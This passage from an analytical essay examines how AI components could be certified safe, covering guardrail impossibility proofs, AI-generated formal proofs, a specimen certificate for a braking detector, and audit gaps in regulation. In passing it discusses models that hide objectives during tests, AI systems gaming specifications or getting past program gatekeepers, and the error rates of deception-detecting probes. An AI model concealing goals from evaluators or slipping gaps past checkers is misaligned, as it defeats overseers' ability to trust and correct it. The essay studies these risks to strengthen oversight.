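This reply is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, the bound is 96.5% after an hour and 42% after a day. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and watching for signs that the model is wrong. Renewing the approval every hour does not remove the accumulated risk unless the monitor catches the errors. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, even though the most important errors may be ones nobody has thought of.

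Proponents of such guarantees also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system could run a factory profitably without predicting what the factory's waste does to a river. Even if it did predict this, people might be unable to extract the prediction in a form they could check.

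They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute an explicit assumption. But different methods need different assumptions. Engineers who test a car on a real road have to assume that the road was representative, but they don't have to assume that their equations for ice and pedestrians are correct. Without an adequate world model, engineers could not produce this kind of proof, but they could still have other evidence of safety.

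Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on the user, what the user does with it, and what counts as harm, which is sometimes disputed. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute for harm may also stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues would let a formal specification use learned components to recognise human concepts, which brings back the problem of verifying a classifier.

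These objections weaken some guarantees about DNA synthesis more than others. Engineers can specify precisely that a machine never produces a sequence on a given list, and the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the human body. They still have to inspect the machine, as Dickson insists. Proving that the machine never produces a sequence that could harm people would require the biology he describes, so his argument is strong against this second guarantee but does not undermine the first. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend starting with tasks of the first kind. Ammann makes a related concession about scientific models of subjects such as epidemics or the economy, where verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

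Because people are especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that permits a range of human behaviour and a proof that covers all of it. This avoids false precision, but it has the same drawback as the traffic model in which any car may swerve at any moment. If the range includes everything a person might do after reading a message, hardly any message can be proved safe. Bengio's bound on harm, which takes the highest estimate among plausible theories, becomes overcautious in a similar way.

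### No finite set of guardrails

Another objection comes from mathematical logic. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The argument for prompts of unlimited length goes as follows:

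1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of at most n bits, and each of them outputs at most one prompt.
2. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. For some unacceptable prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is therefore true.
3. Suppose a checker can verify a proof of such a statement. A search program could then go through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which it finds one.
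4. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. Yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement about x.

The checker therefore cannot verify any such statement for large n. But the statement is about the length of the programs that print x, and a guardrail can block x without computing that length. For example, the policy "block every prompt that contains the word *bomb*" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the argument applies, yet a one-line filter catches them all. A guardrail that blocks every prompt also resists every attack. The search program must also identify which prompts are unacceptable, and a program that can do this for every prompt is already a perfect filter for the policy.

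For prompts of limited length, Vassilev's proof divides into two cases. In one, the statement about x is false, so the checker's failure to prove it shows nothing. The theorem therefore does not establish the conclusion NIST announced. Vassilev's practical advice to look constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds is still good, but the long record of successful jailbreaks supports it better than the theorem does.

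*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a sound version of the limit. It defines a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. If the model can produce any finite text, a guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes all others exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it.

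One direction of the proof is immediate, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, given a perfect guard and a text w, we can go through all prompts and random choices until the model produces w, then check whether the guard blocks it. This decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no perfect guard.

Every guard makes infinitely many mistakes on a policy such as "never output a program that deletes a file when someone runs it", and any guard that blocks all the forbidden programs also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. Amer and colleagues stress that this count does not measure how often mistakes occur in use. They also find cases where perfect enforcement is possible. A policy about outputs of limited length is decidable in principle, though the list of outputs may be too long to store. A monitor that sees each action of a running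 program, and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions because it only has to recognise the next action, not predict the whole run. This supports putting such a monitor between an agent and its tools.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) likewise proves that no guardrail can block every program in certain dangerous sets while allowing all other programs. A finite blacklist cannot even block every program in these sets, because the sets are infinite, so in this narrow sense no finite set of rules is enough.

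Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines a gatekeeper that reads a program before it runs and approves it only on evidence that a machine can check. The rule is that the program must never "open the safe". A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. That program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Watching it run for a million steps reveals no violation, but this does not prove that the next step will obey the rule.

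A safe program can also be impossible to certify under a particular set of proof rules. One such program searches for a proof of its own safety under those rules and does something unsafe if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such proof exists, because finding it would make the program unsafe. The program therefore searches forever and is safe. Adding a rule to certify it creates a new set of rules, which has its own uncertifiable program. A limit on running time makes every case decidable, but for some programs an infallible checker then needs nearly as long as the limit allows.

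These results rule out a gatekeeper that approves every safe program and no unsafe one. A gatekeeper could still be useful if it refused programs whose safety is hard to determine, such as one that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must approve and nothing it must refuse. One way to get such a list is to accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, much as a self-proving model supplies a proof with each answer. This method also rejects safe programs that lack a proof. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficult cases were adversarial rather than typical. That is reassuring for ordinary software, but not for programs that an AI system writes to get past the gatekeeper.

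### When AI writes the proofs

Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that the labour required for proofs, long the main practical objection, is falling. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about 20 person-years on the proofs for some 8,700 lines of code. According to Ammann, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But few organisations could supply the labour to verify a large system at that rate.

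AI systems can now do part of this work. Google DeepMind reported in July 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that Lean checked. Some problems took it up to three days. DeepSeek reported in April 2025 that its Prover-V2 model proved 88.9% of a benchmark of school-competition problems, but only 49 of 658 problems from a harder university competition. These results show that AI can find difficult formal proofs, but they are old by the field's standards and, because they concern mathematics, don't show how much work it takes to verify a large program.

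Ammann claims more broadly that AI agents write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This example is weaker than the claim. It also concerns writing code rather than proving it correct, and faster coding by itself increases the amount of unverified software.

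Proofs that are easy to produce would be a real gain because nobody has to trust the system that finds them. Dalrymple describes the goal as code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program checks. He expects such a checker to be much harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case.

A valid proof can still prove too little. If the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. An AI system that drafts both the specification and the proof can leave such a gap by accident or on purpose, and the checker will accept the result. In the AlphaProof experiment, people translated the problems into formal language by hand.

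Faster proof search does not supply measurements for a world model or settle which risks society accepts, and it cannot make an undecidable policy decidable. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and their assumptions. Her programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases in those specifications. These tools also rely on AI, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

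## What a combined verification standard would require

Cheaper proofs do not settle which specification engineers should prove. The definitions of correctness still disagree about the four detectors at the crossing:

| Detector | Globally robust | Expected loss per approach | Obstacles missed per 100,000 approaches | Meets a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (never brakes) | Yes | 10 | 1,000 | No |
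| A (always brakes) | Yes | 0.99 | 0 | Yes |
| P | No | 0.1495 | 10 | No |
| Q | No | 0.208 | 1 | Yes |

N and A are robust because their answers never change. P has the lowest expected loss, and only A and Q meet the risk limit. Counting the tests each detector passes does not help, because A passes the most, and it stops the car at every crossing.

### An order for the criteria

A risk limit or a logical property separates acceptable detectors from unacceptable ones, while expected loss ranks them. Engineers can therefore apply the limit first and the ranking afterwards:

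1. Reject every detector that exceeds the risk limit. This removes N and P.
2. Of those that remain, choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Q wins with 0.208, against 0.99 for A.
3. Prove the required logical properties of the chosen detector. If it lacks one, go back to step 2 and take the next best.

Proving the properties first would lead to the same choice, but proofs take a lot of computation, and this order requires them for only one detector at a time. Global robustness cannot be a required property, because Q lacks it and the procedure would then select A. The required properties should come from the hazard analysis. For example, if camera noise could hide a pedestrian, engineers can require that noise of a stated size never changes the detector's answer for a listed set of pictures.

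Giving misses a heavier weight in the expected loss can't replace the limit, because the weight sets how many needless stops count as much as one miss, not how many misses are allowed. Q has a lower expected loss than P once a miss counts as more than 1,650 times as bad as a needless stop, and at 2,000 times it has the lowest of the four detectors. But suppose a manufacturer adds a fifth detector, which misses 4 obstacles per 100,000 approaches and stops needlessly 9,900 times. At the 2,000 weighting, its loss is 17,900, compared with 21,800 for Q, so it would be selected despite missing twice as many obstacles as the limit allows.

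The limit also has a drawback. It would fail a detector that missed 2.1 obstacles and never stopped needlessly, even though that detector's expected loss would be about a tenth of Q's if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. A regulator who thinks this is absurd should reconsider the limit for every manufacturer rather than grant one an exception.

*Science of Safe AI* notes that safety can involve several criteria that conflict or cannot be compared, and calls for methods for prioritizing them. It also lists as an open problem how a specification language could include both absolute and statistical definitions of safety. The three steps do not need a single language because they keep the criteria separate, but someone still has to write down each criterion.

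### What existing documents ask for

The document closest to the logical definition is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods and describes four kinds of property. Stability means the output stays the same over a set of inputs, and sensitivity is how much it changes. Relevance is about which inputs influence the output, and reachability is about which states a system can enter when a network controls it. The document treats proof as a complement to statistical evidence but doesn't connect either to a tolerable frequency of harm.

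ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. For each project, manufacturers have to give an assurance argument that unreasonable risk is absent. The standard gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, on the grounds that applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It also leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. A manufacturer could therefore follow it and still not know whether 2 missed obstacles per 100,000 approaches is acceptable.

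ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard. ISO is now working on a full standard and registered the general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as a new project on 7 October 2026. Work on a companion report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. It lists topics that the argument must address but sets no minimum level of safety on the road.

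Aviation engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input activates all of its units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore introduced "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process as well as the result. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* concerns systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must show that the component reaches a stated level of performance and supply a numerical bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs. Theoretical bounds tend to be too loose for deep networks, so applicants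 will probably have to rely mainly on fresh test data.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead. One of the first was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a low-criticality function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at risk.

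An industry standard for both regions is still a draft. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The draft covers only networks that stop learning before release. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", yet it also describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Both statements can hold only if "correct" means "within the accepted error rate", so a certificate has to state that rate beside the verdict.

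Aviation standards grade components from A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, whose failure has no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing above level C, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at A or B. A component whose failure could kill a few people is normally level B, so both documents would probably exclude a function whose failure is as dangerous as the automatic brake's.

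The EU's AI Act applies to many industries. Its duties for high-risk systems were postponed in July 2026 and now start in December 2027. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act gives no figures for either. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing the detailed standards, and their joint committee on AI also worked with ISO and IEC on the document about formal methods. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws, so it would affect the brake only indirectly.

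| Document | Notion of correctness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A logical property of every input in a set | Frequencies, losses and tolerable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No unreasonable risk, supported by an argument | The risk limit and the hazard analysis |
| UL 4600 | Acceptable risk, supported by a safety case | A pass mark |
| EASA's guidance | Required performance, with a bound for new inputs | The two most critical levels |
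| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Performance above a threshold | The two most critical levels, security and human factors |
| AI Act and its standards | Appropriate accuracy and acceptable remaining risk | In the Act itself, any figures |

### The audit gap

A precise requirement is still of little use if no outsider can check it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks for AI. For each one, they compared the level of model access that its accepted evidence assumes with the level that independent evaluators can actually get. The scale runs from seeing only the model's outputs, through documents and partial access to its internals, to full access. The audit gap is the amount by which the assumed level exceeds the actual one.

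Seth and Sankarapu describe seven cases in detail, and each has a gap for at least one of its claims. The widest is in California's SB 53, whose claims about catastrophic risk assume access that outside evaluators do not have. Singapore's AI Verify does best, because it breaks many of its principles down into specific tests. The results depend on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement of what access an evaluator can routinely expect. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

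Their central argument does not depend on those ratings. Suppose a law requires evidence that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during tests produces the same test record as a model that has none, so the record cannot distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

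They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, including bounds on robustness. Tests are adequate for a statistical bound, such as the share of obstacles that a detector misses, but they cannot show that an ordinary network keeps its answer at every point in a region, because no finite set of tests covers the region and a verifier needs the network's weights. An inspector who receives only a test report for Q could check its miss rate but none of its logical properties. The audit gap therefore also affects components that have no hidden objectives.

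For claims about hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which the developer supplies evidence from inside the model. This evidence would come from a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity), an experiment that disables parts of the network, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat each step in a sealed computing environment and publish the results, including failures. Seth and Sankarapu consider some of this feasible for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

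Evidence of this kind also needs error rates. In the cited results, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. The probes were also tested on known kinds of concealment, and a model might conceal things differently.

Illinois SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. An audit requirement closes the gap only if auditors get the access they need to check the claims.

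### What a certificate has to state

We can derive most of what a combined standard would require by asking which omissions from a certificate could mislead a buyer, even if the manufacturer didn't intend them to.

If a miss rate were stated without its operating conditions, a rate measured by day would appear to cover the night. The car also has to be able to detect those conditions. "Good visibility" is not enough unless it is defined by a measurement from a sensor that has been tested.

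The logical properties must be written in a formal language, such as VNN-LIB, and linked to the exact file that the car runs. The certificate should report "unknown" for each property that the verifier neither proved nor disproved. Otherwise, someone who reads a list of 160 proved properties might not know that engineers attempted 200.

The certificate should also state the input distribution and the evidence for it, including where, when and how engineers measured the inputs the component will encounter. Kaur treats this as a separate requirement because all of a component's failures may lie in a region that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of actual use. The component could then pass a flawless test and still be useless, and a larger sample from the same source would not reveal the problem.

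The losses matter twice. They decide which of the acceptable detectors is best, and they also determine how strong the evidence should be. Let L be how many times worse it is to approve a bad detector than to delay a good one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the detector is bad. In Kaur's analysis, the test must multiply those odds by at most

τ = 1/(L × O)

If L is 100 and one in five submitted detectors is bad, O is 1/4 and τ is 0.04, so the evidence must cut the odds that a detector is bad by a factor of 25. A manufacturer that chose L could weaken the test without changing the data, so the certificate has to name who chose L.

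A risk limit must specify the harm, the period or number of uses it covers, and each component's share of the limit. If the detector and the controller could each use the whole limit, the system's risk could reach twice the limit while both certificates remained true.

The confidence level is meaningless without a definition of what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate per prompt lies between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence, but nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience. For the brake, a trial could be a picture, an obstacle or an approach, and a certificate that mixes them could be wrong by a large factor.

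Buyers also need a rule for combining claims. The safe rule, as for contracts, is to add up the permitted failure probabilities and, separately, the chances that the statistical bounds are false. A manufacturer may multiply probabilities only if another entry in the certificate supports independence. A logical proof adds nothing to either total if its assumptions hold and the checker is sound.

Someone other than the manufacturer must be able to check all this. For a logical property, the manufacturer must supply a proof that a small trusted program can check, and for a statistical bound, the raw counts, the recorded inputs and the analysis program. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show why a published percentage is not enough. They audited their own checks of safety benchmarks and found five ways in which implementation details, invisible in the reported numbers, could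 produce the conclusion. None of their results met all the conditions they had set for a confirmed finding. The study covered only two models and five benchmarks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Finally, the certificate must list what voids it, including retraining. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance a change of processor or software platform also requires a new analysis. This is sensible, since networks can behave differently when the hardware adds numbers in a different order. The certificate should also set a threshold for failures in use above which it is void, so that no one has to argue after an accident about whether the evidence has changed.

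### A specimen certificate for Q

The following certificate contains all these entries. Its figures are invented, but the bounds follow from them.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Detector Q, one exact model file, on one type of camera and processor |
| Operating conditions | Listed city crossings in daylight, without snow or fog, at up to 50 km/h |
| Logical property | At each of 200 listed pictures of obstacles, the answer stays "obstacle" if every colour value changes by at most one level. Proved for all 200 |
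| Input distribution | An obstacle in at most 1.05% of approaches. Evidence: 2,000 in 200,000 approaches, logged at random over a year |
| Losses | 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a needless stop, set by the road safety authority |
| Risk limits for the brake | Per 100,000 approaches: 2 failures to brake for an obstacle and 25,000 needless stops, set by the same authority |
| Division of the first limit | 1.8 for the detector, 0.2 for the controller and the mechanical brakes |
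| Test results | 20 misses among 20,000 different obstacles, and 4,000 needless stops in 20,000 clear approaches |
| Guarantee | Per 100,000 approaches: at most 1.7 misses and 20,700 needless stops |
| Confidence level | 95% that all the statistical bounds hold |
| Rule for combining claims | Add failure probabilities, and add the chances that bounds are false |
| Material for checkers | Model file, proofs, test recordings with labels, and the analysis program |
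| Void if | The model, camera or processor changes, obstacles appear in more than 1.05% of approaches, or Q misses more than 25 obstacles in a million approaches |

The guarantee rests on three measured quantities, so each bound may be false with a probability of 1 in 60, which adds up to 5%. At that level, 20 misses among 20,000 obstacles give an upper bound of about 0.16% on the miss rate, and the logged approaches give the bound of 1.05% on how often obstacles appear. The detector therefore misses an obstacle in at most

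0.16% × 1.05% ≈ 1.7 of 100,000 approaches

This multiplication does not assume independence, because the first figure is already the probability of a miss given that an obstacle is present.

The shorter test of 1,497 obstacles would not have been enough, even with no misses, because it would show only that the miss rate is at most 0.2%. Multiplying this by 1.05% gives up to 2.1 misses per 100,000 approaches, which exceeds the limit for the whole brake. Because the standard divides that limit and allows for uncertainty about the distribution, a certified component has to perform better than the headline limit suggests.

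The last entry needs to allow for chance. A detector that used exactly its share would miss 18 obstacles in a million approaches on average, and more than 25 about 4.5% of the time. A threshold of 18 would lead to the withdrawal of many acceptable detectors, while a threshold of 50 would delay the withdrawal of a bad one. Someone also has to find the misses, for instance by comparing the camera with radar, since a detector cannot report the obstacles it overlooks.

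### Cost

If obstacles appear in 1% of approaches, finding 20,000 of them takes about 2 million approaches. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 10,000 approaches a year would reach that number in about ten weeks, with the detector running in the background while people drive. The expense is modest for a car sold in large numbers, but it could keep a small company out of the market.

Retraining is a harder problem. Dolcetti and colleagues note that engineers need to repeat verification only when the model changes, and they suggest incremental methods for models that change regularly. A manufacturer that retrains every month could run each new version on the stored recordings within hours. But once engineers have used those recordings to choose between versions, the recordings no longer count as a fresh sample. An independent body could withhold the recordings and limit the number of attempts,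 but would eventually have to collect more.

The testing time also depends on the permitted miss rate. If that rate were 100 times lower, the same fleet would need about 20 years. Testing one detector cannot support a certificate for harms that rare, so the standard would have to require other evidence or rule out approval. Kaur proposes a similar rule for language models, under which a laboratory should declare when a harm is too rare for feasible tests and name the evidence it relies on instead. The objection therefore succeeds for the rarest harms, but verification is expensive there because so little is known about the component, and cheaper paperwork would not add to that knowledge.

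### False precision

The figure of 1.7 looks more exact than it is, because the 95% covers only sampling error and not, for example, errors in the labels. The 20,000 obstacles in the test are only those that the people labelling the recordings noticed. If they overlooked ten pedestrians in dark clothes and Q missed them too, the true count would be 30 misses among 20,010 obstacles. The bound would then rise to about 2.3, which is above the limit for the whole brake and would reverse the verdict.

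This is a good reason to distrust a bound that appears without its inputs, but not to omit the bound, because the calculation also shows how accurate the labels need to be. A second team could label a random sample of the recordings with the help of radar, and the certificate could include an allowance for the errors they find. Manufacturers should also round bounds upwards and avoid decimal places that the evidence does not support.

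Some uncertainties have no such remedy. For example, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that the hazard analysis missed something. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and a combined standard would also need both. It should keep them separate, so that nobody turns an engineer's confidence in the hazard analysis into a probability and multiplies it by a measured rate.

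### Who may set the limits

The hardest objection is that the certificate assumes some institution has the authority to decide that 2 missed obstacles per 100,000 approaches is acceptable and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Engineers have no special standing to decide this, and the pedestrians who bear much of the risk haven't agreed to either judgment.

ISO/PAS 8800, however, lets each manufacturer decide how much risk to accept in its argument, which gives the manufacturer a conflict of interest. For their audits, Seth and Sankarapu propose that an independent body set minimum thresholds, which the developer and the verifier may tighten but not relax. The same arrangement would suit the brake. A public authority would set the limits, a manufacturer could promise stricter ones, and the certificate would state both.

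People also don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless stop. Under the order of criteria above, they would choose Q for any limit of at least 1 but less than 10 misses per 100,000 approaches, as long as they consider a miss less than 79,200 times as bad as a needless stop. Someone who puts that ratio at 100 and someone who puts it at 50,000 would both choose Q. If they used expected loss alone, the first would choose P and the second Q. Setting the limit first therefore means that most of the disagreement is about the limit itself, a single number that a legislature or regulator can debate in public.

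This works because the four detectors are far apart. With dozens of similar products, small changes to the limit would alter the result, and countries could reasonably choose different limits. A public body also isn't legitimate just because a certificate names it. If that body consulted only manufacturers, pedestrians could at least see from the entry whose decision to challenge.

For a general-purpose AI system, the objection is much stronger. A road authority has jurisdiction over a crossing and long experience of accidents there. No existing body has comparable authority over harms that could cross every border, and there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate their frequency from. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such limits through collective deliberation, but a standard cannot create the institution needed to do this.
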